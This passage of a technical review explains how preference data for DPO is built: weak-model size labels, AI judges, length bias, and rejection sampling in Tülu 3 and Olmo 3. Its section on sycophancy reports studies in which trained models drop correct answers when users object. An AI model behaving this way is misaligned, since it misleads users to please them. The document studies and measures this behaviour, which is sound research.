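For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues simplified the recipe behind Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes the original recipe, which extends the UltraFeedback pipeline. In both, four models from a pool answer each prompt and an AI judge scores the answers. Tülu 3 switches the judge to GPT-4o and adds responses from the SFT model that is about to be trained. Its pool includes models with around 70 billion parameters, and Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts.

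Their replacement keeps the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but uses no strong model at all. Qwen 2.5 3B writes every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B writes every rejected one. Nothing compares the two responses, because the label follows from the size of the generator, the model that wrote the response. Writing the responses takes about 6% of the original computation. The researchers built two more datasets in the same way and averaged each trained policy's scores over 11 benchmarks:

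| Preference data | Larger generator's own score | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset matched the Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower (3.98 against 4.44 on average). The 0.4-point lead means little because Geng and colleagues trained their best configuration with five random seeds and kept the best run, as the Tülu 3 developers did. The recipe also raised another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

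Qwen 2.5 3B is "weak" only in some skills. It scores about the same as the SFT model on average, but it is far better at competition maths (63.1 against 31.2 on the MATH benchmark). It leads the SFT model on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and those seven account for about 85% of the policy's total gain, so the gain comes mostly from skills in which the generator was already ahead of the policy.

The benchmarks on which the generator scored lower than the SFT model provide better evidence for the hypothesis. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 and the SFT model 71.3, yet the trained policy reached 78.6. With the smallest pair of models, the larger generator scored 66.2 on GSM8K, and the policy rose from 76.0 to 79.8. A policy can evidently learn from models weaker than itself, though these gains are smaller than the average suggests.

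### Model size as a labeller

The size rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs. If GPT-4o's labels are the standard, the flip rate is 19.5%, within the range where random flips did moderate harm. Relabelling the pairs with GPT-4o did not improve the policy's average score (62.9, against 63.4 with the size rule). It raised the TruthfulQA score from 57.7 to 62.4 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score. Geng and colleagues attribute the lower score to GPT-4o's bias towards long answers. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, and AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

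In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked size labels for seven pairs of generators against known answers, a stricter standard than GPT-4o's judgments. Exactly one of the two answers was right in only 18 to 24% of cases. In those cases, the size rule picked the right answer 84.5 to 89.1% of the time on questions that required searching for information, but only about 66% of the time in maths. Even so, DPO on the maths pairs raised Qwen3-8B's average over four reasoning benchmarks from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the generators.

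The rule fails when the larger model is not better in the relevant respect. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer responses from the search model ZeroSearch 7B over those from ZeroSearch 3B, and its score on a search benchmark fell by 1.3 points. They suspect that the two ZeroSearch models differed in more than skill because they had trained in environments of different difficulty.

Similarly, the size rule prefers the worse model on safety. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with average resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1 in Geng and colleagues' tests. Training on responses from this pair cut the policy's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so part of the decline probably comes from the prompts that the two datasets share.

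### Why two weak teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Here a model is a vector θ that sorts an input x into one of two classes by the sign of θ · x. One vector, θ*, sorts every input correctly. When the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model's error rate is the angle between its vector and θ*, divided by 180°. A student at an angle of 36° is right 80% of the time, while teachers at 54° and 72° are right 70% and 60% of the time.

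Training rewards the student for preferring the better teacher's answer to the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two parts of the gradient cancel. Over many inputs, the remaining steps move the student in the direction

v = θ₊ − θ₋

where θ₊ is the better teacher and θ₋ the worse one, both scaled to length 1. In the example, the part of v that points towards θ* is cos 54° − cos 72° = 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. It is positive whenever θ₊ is the more accurate teacher, however poor both may be.

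The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors and points at right angles to θ*. It does the most harm when it lines up with the student's own error. With α₊, α₋ and α₀ for the cosines of the three angles, training helps at first if

(α₊ − α₋)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the student's error and the error in v)

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for the student and teachers above, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

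The theorem guarantees an improvement, but not a large one. If the errors of all three models are at right angles to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at only about 80.2%. After that, the teachers' errors build up faster than the useful signal, and with endless training the student's accuracy would fall to about 57%, below that of both teachers. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their error cancels in the subtraction, and the student can reach about 87%. This may be one reason to choose both teachers from the same model family.

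The proof uses a simplified loss without DPO's gradient weight, so pairs that the student already orders correctly continue to change its parameters. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are random. Teachers that learned from text similar to the student's may well share its errors, and the condition could then fail.

### Where the gains level off

To see how large the gap must be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They always labelled the larger model's response as preferred and measured the gap with GPT-4o's ratings. The policy's score rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data followed the same curve.

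*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports a similar plateau for Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method related to DPO. Raising the required rating gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, but the win rate against GPT-4o stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The larger gap may have made up for the missing pairs, so the gap could still matter above one point.

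The quality of the chosen responses also mattered in the Qwen experiments, mainly when it was low. When the 1.5B model wrote them, the policy gained less than the size of the gap would predict. Once the generator was about as good as the policy, improving the generator further added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the generator was better than the policy, and the benefit kept growing with the generator's quality. Still, DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from strong responses, which may have left less for SFT to add.

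Two datasets made the policy worse than it was before training. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because DPO then makes good answers less probable.

The plateau may depend on the task. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on maths problems. They took the rejected responses from the same 3-billion-parameter model throughout and the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Maths scores hardly changed, while science and coding scores rose steadily.

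Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is harder to fit into the theory. They took both responses from one 4-billion-parameter model and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% in maths before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% after DPO. It improved with every combination of right and wrong answers, including pairs in which the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain may instead have nothing to do with which response is better, and a run with random labels would help to separate the two explanations. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the pairs did lower the average.

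### When the policy learns to recognise the generator

Two generators differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine what happens when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. Someone who looked only for bullet points, and guessed when both responses or neither had them, would identify the chosen response 75% of the time. In general, if the two models write independently and show a feature in shares p₊ and p₋ of their responses,

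accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p₊ − p₋|

More data from the same generators does not reduce this accuracy. Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. If the larger model uses more bullet points in maths and fewer in coding, the differences may cancel overall, but the policy can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject. Such features stop predicting the label when the generators vary and each supplies the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, unless better models do show these features more often.

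Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which pairs responses from many models and uses an AI judge's labels. They kept the prompts and replaced all the responses with those of a single pair of generators, labelled by size. They repeated this for five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They also built a version with nine generators and no judge, in which they ranked the generators by benchmark scores and took the chosen response from the higher-ranked one. The changes in average score over seven benchmarks, in points, were:

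| Policy | Many generators, AI judge | One pair of generators (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Single pairs did worse than the original data for all four policies. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model for which the developers had designed the prompts, gained 4.80 points from the original data and lost 0.14 on average from the single pairs, so a mismatch between prompts and policy can't explain the result. IFEval, the one of the seven benchmarks that tests how well a model follows instructions, accounts for about 40% to 80% of the shortfall, depending on the policy.

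Several measurements suggest that the policies learned shortcuts. During training, they ordered the chosen and rejected responses correctly more often with single pairs than with the original data, a difference of about 27%, yet they improved less on the benchmarks. The chosen response was the longer one in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% in the original data. In the OLMo 2 pairs, formatting predicted the label but length did not. On grade-school maths problems, a simple classifier using only 11 formatting features separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83% for one OLMo 2 pair, where 50% is chance. It reached 100% for another pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme case.

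This is strong evidence that shortcuts exist, but weaker evidence that they caused the poor results. Curci and colleagues did not remove the shortcuts directly, because the relevant features vary too much between subjects. The version with nine generators is an indirect test, and it changes the quality of the generators as well as their number. A closer comparison mixed seven generators, all from the earlier pairs, and gave an average gain of 0.65 points across the four policies, compared with 0.42 for single pairs. In that mixture, each generator still wrote only chosen or only rejected responses, so its style could reveal the label.

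Sun and colleagues' results also suggest that mixing data from several fixed pairs of generators does not improve on the best single pair. Qwen3-8B scored 74.9 when trained on data from three pairs together. When it was trained on each pair separately, the average score was 75.1 and the best was 77.2. Merging the weight changes from the three separate training runs raised the score to 79.3.

Single pairs may have worked so well for Geng and colleagues partly because their benchmarks included AlpacaEval 2, which supplied more than a third of the total gain and which Curci and colleagues did not use. But the policy also gained more than four points on average over the other ten benchmarks. Length may have mattered too. In the Qwen 2.5 data, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so any shortcut based on length would have favoured shorter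 responses, which a length-corrected benchmark does not penalise.

Tuning may also explain the different results. Curci and colleagues found that single pairs needed unusually low learning rates, and some of their early runs left out the lowest rates, which may have put those pairs at a disadvantage. Geng and colleagues searched low learning rates, several dataset sizes and, for their best dataset, five seeds. The policies also differed in size. Geng and colleagues' main successes were with SFT models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, while the SFT model that failed to improve in the later study had only 1 billion. The size rule can therefore work very well, but a developer can't assume it will. The developers of Olmo 3 used it alongside pairs labelled by an AI judge.

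### Chosen quality or quality gap?

The finding that weak chosen responses suffice seems to contradict Pan and colleagues' conclusion that chosen quality dominates. The two studies are unusually easy to compare, because both trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT and they share five benchmarks. The gains over the SFT model, in points, were:

| Preference data | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU | Source |
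|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, best over worst | 23.8 | 15.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | Pan and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, low over worst | 13.1 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.7 | Pan and colleagues |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 20.6 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 3.7 | Geng and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 23.9 | 10.9 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 3.3 | Geng and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 3.6 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Geng and colleagues |

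The studies used different prompts and training settings, so small differences between their results mean little. But on AlpacaEval 2, where Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses had the largest effect, responses from a 3-billion-parameter model produced as large a gain as the best responses in their collection. A large improvement evidently doesn't require excellent chosen responses. Pan and colleagues' own data support this, since even their low-quality chosen responses improved the policy on four of the five benchmarks.

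The findings about the gap are compatible. Even the smallest average gap in Pan and colleagues' data was fairly clear. If it was already past the point where Geng and colleagues' curve flattens, widening it should add little, as Pan and colleagues found.

The two papers do disagree about how much the quality of the chosen responses matters. Pan and colleagues gained 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 from better chosen responses, even with the gap between chosen and rejected responses held nearly constant. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit once the model generating the chosen responses was as good as the policy. The difference may come partly from the range of quality each paper tested. Geng and colleagues found a clear benefit below the policy's level, so the results would agree if Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses were worse than the policy's own.

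The choice of benchmarks accounts for some of the rest. Training on Pan and colleagues' best chosen responses instead of their low-quality ones raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, which would add only about one point to an average over 11 benchmarks. The studies also varied quality in different ways. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick individual responses, which may favour what the AlpacaEval judge rewards. Geng and colleagues changed the model that wrote all the chosen responses and tuned the training settings for each dataset, and this tuning would tend to narrow the differences between datasets.

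*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) includes a small experiment on pairs with no score gap. It used 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same high score, and 2,000 in which both had the same low score. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.7% for Llama-3-8B and 4.2% for Mistral-7B with the high-scoring pairs, and 2.9% and 3.3% with the low-scoring pairs. Without a gap, good responses were hardly more useful than bad ones, although the test could have missed a moderate effect because the win rates were so low.

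## How the preference data for Olmo 3 was built

The Allen Institute for AI published enough about Olmo 3's preference data for others to check what the size rule and the AI judge each contributed. The institute described how it built this family of open models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), and released the data, code and model from each stage of training. The family includes Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. The Instruct model went through SFT, then DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs, then reinforcement learning.

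### Three sources of pairs

About 125,000 of the pairs follow the size rule from the delta learning hypothesis. Qwen3-32B writes the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, with about a fiftieth as many parameters, writes the rejected one.

GPT-4.1 labelled another 125,000 or so. Four models from a pool of more than 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers using the UltraFeedback prompts. The best answer became the chosen response and the worst became the rejected one. The developers also tried GPT-5 as the judge, but GPT-4.1 did better in early tests.

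The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations, which the developers made by extending prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data. For half of the pairs, a language model wrote follow-up requests. For the other half, the developers inserted related questions or paraphrases as earlier turns. The two conversations in a pair differ only in the final response, so the preference label clearly applies to that response. The chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o, and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B or GPT-3.5.

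### Better responses did not help until the gap widened

The judge-labelled part began as an update of the pipeline behind OLMo 2, the previous generation. Ettinger and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and brought in newer models to write the responses. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model on each version of the data and averaged its scores over nine benchmarks, five of which appear here:

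| Preference data | Average | MATH | LiveCodeBench | BigBenchHard | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 17.9 | 47.7 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 12.7 | 55.6 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Updated judge pipeline | 55.4 | 72.2 | 14.7 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| + weak models always included | 56.3 | 71.6 | 18.2 | 50.4 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| + worst response rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 19.1 | 53.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
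| Size rule only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 22.0 | 49.5 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Size rule and judge | 60.4 | 80.0 | 21.1 | 66.9 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The update brought no gain on average. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points but lowered scores on BigBenchHard, a set of reasoning tasks, and on IFEval. The developers suspected that the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed.

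The developers therefore made the rejected responses worse. They required exactly two of the four answers to each prompt to come from a list of seven smaller or older models, which raised the average score by 0.9 points. With random sampling, at least two weak models would have appeared only about a third of the time. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer added another 1.1 points. Neither change would have made the chosen responses better, so the gain probably came from the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that a wider gap helps up to a point. Both gains are small, though, and the developers report only one score for each dataset.

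The size rule alone did about as well as the best judge-labelled data. It was better for maths and for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, while the judge's labels were better for IFEval and BigBenchHard. Combining the two gave the highest average, 2.8 points above the size rule alone. About two thirds of that lead came from BigBenchHard, where the combination scored 13 points more than either source. On the other eight benchmarks, the lead averaged only one point.

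The developers also used GPT-4.1 to judge AlpacaEval 2, which may have inflated the scores but can't explain most of the gain. A policy trained on GPT-4.1's labels might have learned to write responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly. However, the policy trained with the size rule, which used no GPT-4.1 labels, reached almost the same score.

For Olmo 3 Think, the developers relied on the size rule because few open models show their reasoning, so a judge would have had little variety to choose from. SFT on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered an early version's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO with the same responses as the chosen ones raised it to 72.9. In Geng and colleagues' results, SFT still helped when the generator was better than the policy, but here it hurt even though Qwen3-32B scored 83.2, well above the policy. The developers guess that this happened because the policy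 had already learned from better responses during its earlier SFT.

### Which prompts, and how many pairs

The developers found it harder to choose the prompts systematically. When they replaced half of a general mix with coding prompts in a development run, the score on one coding benchmark fell from 68.5 to 51.7. Leaving coding prompts out of the mix lowered that score only to 65.9, while leaving out safety prompts lowered it to 51.0. It is evidently hard to predict from a prompt's topic which skill the pair will improve, since that depends on how the two responses differ. The developers eventually wrote nine candidate mixes by hand and kept the one that scored best.

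More pairs did not always help either. With size-rule pairs, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the dataset reached about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell, while scores on AIME 2024, a maths competition, were still rising. Ettinger and colleagues connect this to theoretical work on the value of stopping preference training early. In Geng and colleagues' model, for instance, the two generators' errors eventually build up faster than the useful signal. This could well happen later for skills in which the generators differ greatly, as these two presumably do in competition maths, but the developers did not test this. They tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate and chose a compromise between tasks.

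### Chosen responses that are mostly longer

Before filtering, the chosen response was often much longer than the rejected one. It was longer by at least 538 tokens in a fifth of the judge-labelled pairs, and by at least 564 in a fifth of the size-rule pairs. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. The size rule doesn't assess the responses, but it also favours length because larger models tend to write more.

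Recent judges still prefer longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided. Those longer summaries may have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) controls for this with 50 pairs in which the longer answer elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. Three of its judges still tended to prefer the longer version, although they also detected when cutting an answer short had made it worse.

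A policy trained on such pairs learns to write at length. Olmo 3's version of DPO divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens, |y|, so the margin becomes

m = β · log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) / |y₊| − β · log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)) / |y₋|

With β set to 5, the log ratio of a 500-token response is multiplied by 5/500 = 0.01. This stops a long response from dominating the margin just because it has more tokens, but the policy can still learn that chosen responses are longer. The developers therefore also filtered the chat and multi-turn parts of the data, keeping only pairs whose responses differed by at most 100 tokens. They did not apply this limit to the other parts, since long answers help with reasoning tasks.

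The filter made the model's answers much shorter. It also lowered some scores after DPO, mainly in maths, but the developers preferred the shorter answers in almost all of their informal tests. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model that had started with shorter answers performed better, possibly because this stage cut responses off at 8,000 tokens and a concise model could fit more useful reasoning into that limit.

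### Sycophancy after the DPO stage

Length is easy to measure, so a developer can filter for it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the model also learned sycophantic agreement from the same data, and that no filter they tried could remove this effect. In sycophantic agreement, a model drops a correct answer because the user objects to it.

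Each model answered 1,000 easy multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which all 49 models in the study got right at first. After each answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook gives a different answer. None of the objections named an alternative. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

| Model and training data | Sycophancy rate (%) |
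|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 12.5 |
| … after DPO on all the preference data | 31.6 |
| … after reinforcement learning (final model) | 33.0 |
| … after DPO on judge-labelled pairs only | 21.1 |
| … after DPO on size-rule pairs only | 38.1 |
| … after DPO on size-rule pairs with labels reversed | 0.6 |
| … after further SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 11.4 |
| … after DPO on its original, judge-labelled data | 7.0 |
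| … after DPO on the same prompts, Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0 |

DPO raised the rate to two and a half times its earlier value, and the size-rule pairs raised it about three times as much as the judge-labelled ones. With Tülu 3's original responses and labels, DPO slightly lowered the rate, but with responses from the two Qwen3 models to the same prompts, DPO more than doubled it. The prompts therefore did not cause the increase. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad responses also raised the rate, to between 32% and 45%.

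These figures depend on how the user objects. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a specific wrong answer. The SFT model already gave in to these 97.5% of the time, and the DPO model did so 96.7% of the time. So DPO mainly made the model yield to objections it had previously resisted.

This helps explain why *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the same model. It measured sycophancy after each training stage on three other benchmarks. After SFT, Olmo 3 7B's sycophancy scores were already 60.5% on factual questions with user rebuttals, 79.6% on agreement with the user's opinions, and 83.9% on flattering personal advice. DPO added only 3.3, 2.2 and 4.0 points respectively. The paper concludes that sycophancy comes mostly from earlier training, and on its benchmarks it does. Its rebuttals escalate to arguments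 and citations, so they are probably closer to the objections that the SFT model already gave in to.

### Correct labels, unwanted lesson

Blank and colleagues found no examples in the data of a model giving in to the user, though one would expect some. Only 4% of the pairs have several turns. The user corrects the model on a fact in just 11 of those, and the two responses in each of these pairs differ only in general quality.

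The data do not appear to reward agreement with the user in general. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's view on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chosen and rejected responses had nearly the same average scores (0.501 and 0.511). When only one response endorsed the user's view, it was the chosen one in 87.3% of pairs if the view was true and 10.6% if it was false.

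On this evidence, the labels were correct and even favoured responses that corrected the user, but the policy still became more sycophantic. Each label applies to a whole response, so DPO reinforces whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including traits that no labeller considered. Unlike the systematic label errors discussed earlier, this problem would persist with a more accurate judge, because the labels would stay the same.

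The text may still contain a faint trace of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues identified a direction in each model's activations that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how far the training responses pointed along it. In Olmo 3's preference data, chosen responses scored slightly higher than rejected ones on average, although the median difference was zero.

### What the two generators pass on

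Blank and colleagues traced the policy's sycophancy to the models that wrote the responses. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)), where p₊(y) and p₋(y) are the two models' probabilities of producing response y. The same ratio appears in Pan and colleagues' formula for the trained policy. Whatever the first model does more often than the second earns a positive reward. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted that the policy's sycophancy would depend on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates. Qwen3-32B's rate is 13.6% and Qwen3-0.6B's is 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20.

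They tested this with 15 pairs of generators from three model families, answering the same prompts each time. The log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained policies' rates. Some of the results, all starting from the SFT model's 12.5%, were:

| Chosen / rejected generator | Generators' own rates (%) | Policy's rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B / Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6 / 0.6 | 38.1 |
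| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 5.3 / 6.7 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-14B | 6.7 / 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B / Llama-3.2-1B | 44.9 / 24.2 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B / Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2 / 44.9 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B / OLMo-2-32B | 46.4 / 27.1 | 17.9 |
| OLMo-2-32B / OLMo-2-7B | 27.1 / 46.4 | 11.9 |

The OLMo 2 models are a useful test because the larger one is less sycophantic. Preferring the smaller model raised the policy's sycophancy rate and preferring the larger one did not, as the explanation predicts. The Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B pair contradicts the explanation. The 14B model is slightly less sycophantic, yet preferring it nearly doubled the policy's rate, and preferring the 4B model halved it. Among the Qwen3 models, favouring the larger generator always made the policy more sycophantic, so something else that comes with size probably contributes.

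The explanation is also missing a step. The ratio describes the responses in a dataset with almost no conversations in which a user objects, so the policy must somehow carry the difference over to that new situation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that such transfer can happen. It selected ordinary preference pairs for which a system prompt describing some trait would make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO on those pairs gave the policy more of the trait, although the prompt never appeared in the training data.

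### Attempts to remove it

Blank and colleagues looked for a small set of training pairs that a developer could delete to make the policy less sycophantic. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, and ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two responses matched that change. Removing as many as 60,000 of the closest matches did not reduce the sycophancy. Earlier researchers had used the same method on a different unwanted behaviour, and removing 30,000 pairs reduced it by 63%.

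The researchers used the selection method from the system-prompt experiment to find the 25,000 size-rule pairs most likely to encourage giving in. With Olmo 3's training settings, training on these pairs made the policy no more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random ones, and leaving them out did not reduce sycophancy. The method did find pairs that increased sycophancy in an older preference dataset. The signal that encourages sycophancy seems to be spread thinly across nearly all the size-rule pairs.

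Using fewer pairs reduces the effect. DPO on 10,000 random size-rule pairs gave a rate of 14.3%, compared with 27.3% for 50,000 and 31.1% for 75,000. But AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic scores keep improving until about 75,000 pairs, so a developer who used fewer would lose some of that improvement. Reversing the labels almost eliminates sycophancy on this test, but it teaches the policy to imitate the weaker model. The policy's MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many of its answers reached the length limit before naming an option.

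Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. In practice, they suggest having a judge choose from a large pool of models, so that no single model's habits consistently mark a response as chosen or rejected. The lower sycophancy rates for judge-labelled data support this, although Olmo 3's judge-labelled pairs still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. They did not build a dataset from models deliberately matched for sycophancy, so it is unclear how much of the size rule's benefit for maths and coding such a dataset would keep.

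## Reward models that select the pairs before training

A reward model can do the job that GPT-4.1 did for Olmo 3 with less computation, because it outputs a score without writing out a judgement. This brings back the component that DPO removed, but the reward model now scores a fixed set of responses before ordinary DPO training starts.

### Sampling from the optimal policy

One argument for selecting pairs with a reward model before training comes from DPO's theory. DPO is meant to estimate the optimal policy for the reward behind the labels. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, argue that the best data for this are pairs sampled from the optimal policy itself. A policy trained on limited data can't be accurate for all responses, so it makes sense to label the kind that the finished policy will write. With unlimited data,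 the source of the pairs would hardly matter, since the Bradley-Terry formula applies to any two responses.

Nobody can sample from the optimal policy before training has found it. Liu and colleagues approximate it with a method they call RSO, for statistical rejection sampling optimization:

1. Train a reward model on human preference data.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from the SFT model and score them.
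3. Accept each response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its score and r_max is the highest score among the responses not yet accepted. Continue until there are eight.
4. Pair up the eight, let the reward model label each pair, and run DPO.

The acceptance rule follows from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability under the SFT model by exp(r/β)/Z(x). Rejection sampling accepts each response with probability proportional to that factor. Dividing by the factor's largest value keeps the probabilities at or below 1 and cancels Z(x), which is impractical to compute.

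Suppose three responses have rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and β is 0.5. Their acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.67 and 0.20. If the SFT model writes all three equally often, they make up 53%, 36% and 11% of the accepted responses over many draws, which are their probabilities under the optimal policy. RSO accepts each response only once, so it matches these shares only approximately. After it accepts the first response, the highest remaining reward is 0.8, and the third response's acceptance probability rises to 0.30.

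β expresses how far the developer trusts the reward model. At β = 0.05, the response with a reward of 0.8 would have only a 2% chance at first. As β approaches zero, RSO simply keeps the eight highest scores, and when β is very large it ignores the scores. Liu and colleagues tried 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit summaries and found that 0.5 worked best, even with the reward model itself as the judge. In the DPO loss, however, they set β to 0.05. The derivation uses a single β for both steps, so it motivates the method without guaranteeing the result.

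Their reward model is an 11-billion-parameter T5 model that compares two responses. A single response's score is the model's log odds that it beats a baseline response from the SFT model. The reward model agreed with held-out human labels on 73% of summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs.

### Three ways to build the pairs

Liu and colleagues compared RSO with two alternatives, using the same loss and a 770-million-parameter policy. The first trained directly on the human-labelled dataset, as in ordinary DPO. The second trained on random pairs from the SFT model, labelled by the reward model, without rejection sampling. The win rates below are against reference responses. For the last column, human raters picked the best response from the three policies.

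| Task | Source of pairs | Win rate, reward model as judge (%) | Win rate, AI judge (%) | Picked as best by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Human-labelled dataset | 84.4 | 67.7 | 21 |
| Reddit summaries | SFT samples, reward-model labels | 88.6 | 69.0 | 10 |
| Reddit summaries | RSO | 92.4 | 71.9 | 48 |
| Anthropic dialogues | Human-labelled dataset | 51.6 | 24.0 | 15 |
| Anthropic dialogues | SFT samples, reward-model labels | 85.1 | 39.6 | 22 |
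| Anthropic dialogues | RSO | 86.9 | 41.0 | 31 |

RSO won on every measure, but rejection sampling was not always the main reason. On dialogues, its win rate under the AI judge rose by 17 points in total, and 15.6 of those came from switching to the SFT model's own responses with reward-model labels. On summaries, the total gain was much smaller, and about two thirds of it came from rejection sampling. On both tasks, rejection sampling contributed more to the gain measured by human raters than to the gain measured by the AI judge.

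The raters' preferences also differed from the reward model's scores on summaries. Using the reward model to label random SFT samples raised the win rate as measured by that same model, but the raters picked the resulting policy's summaries half as often as ordinary DPO's. The same thing happened with a second loss function (11% against 21%).

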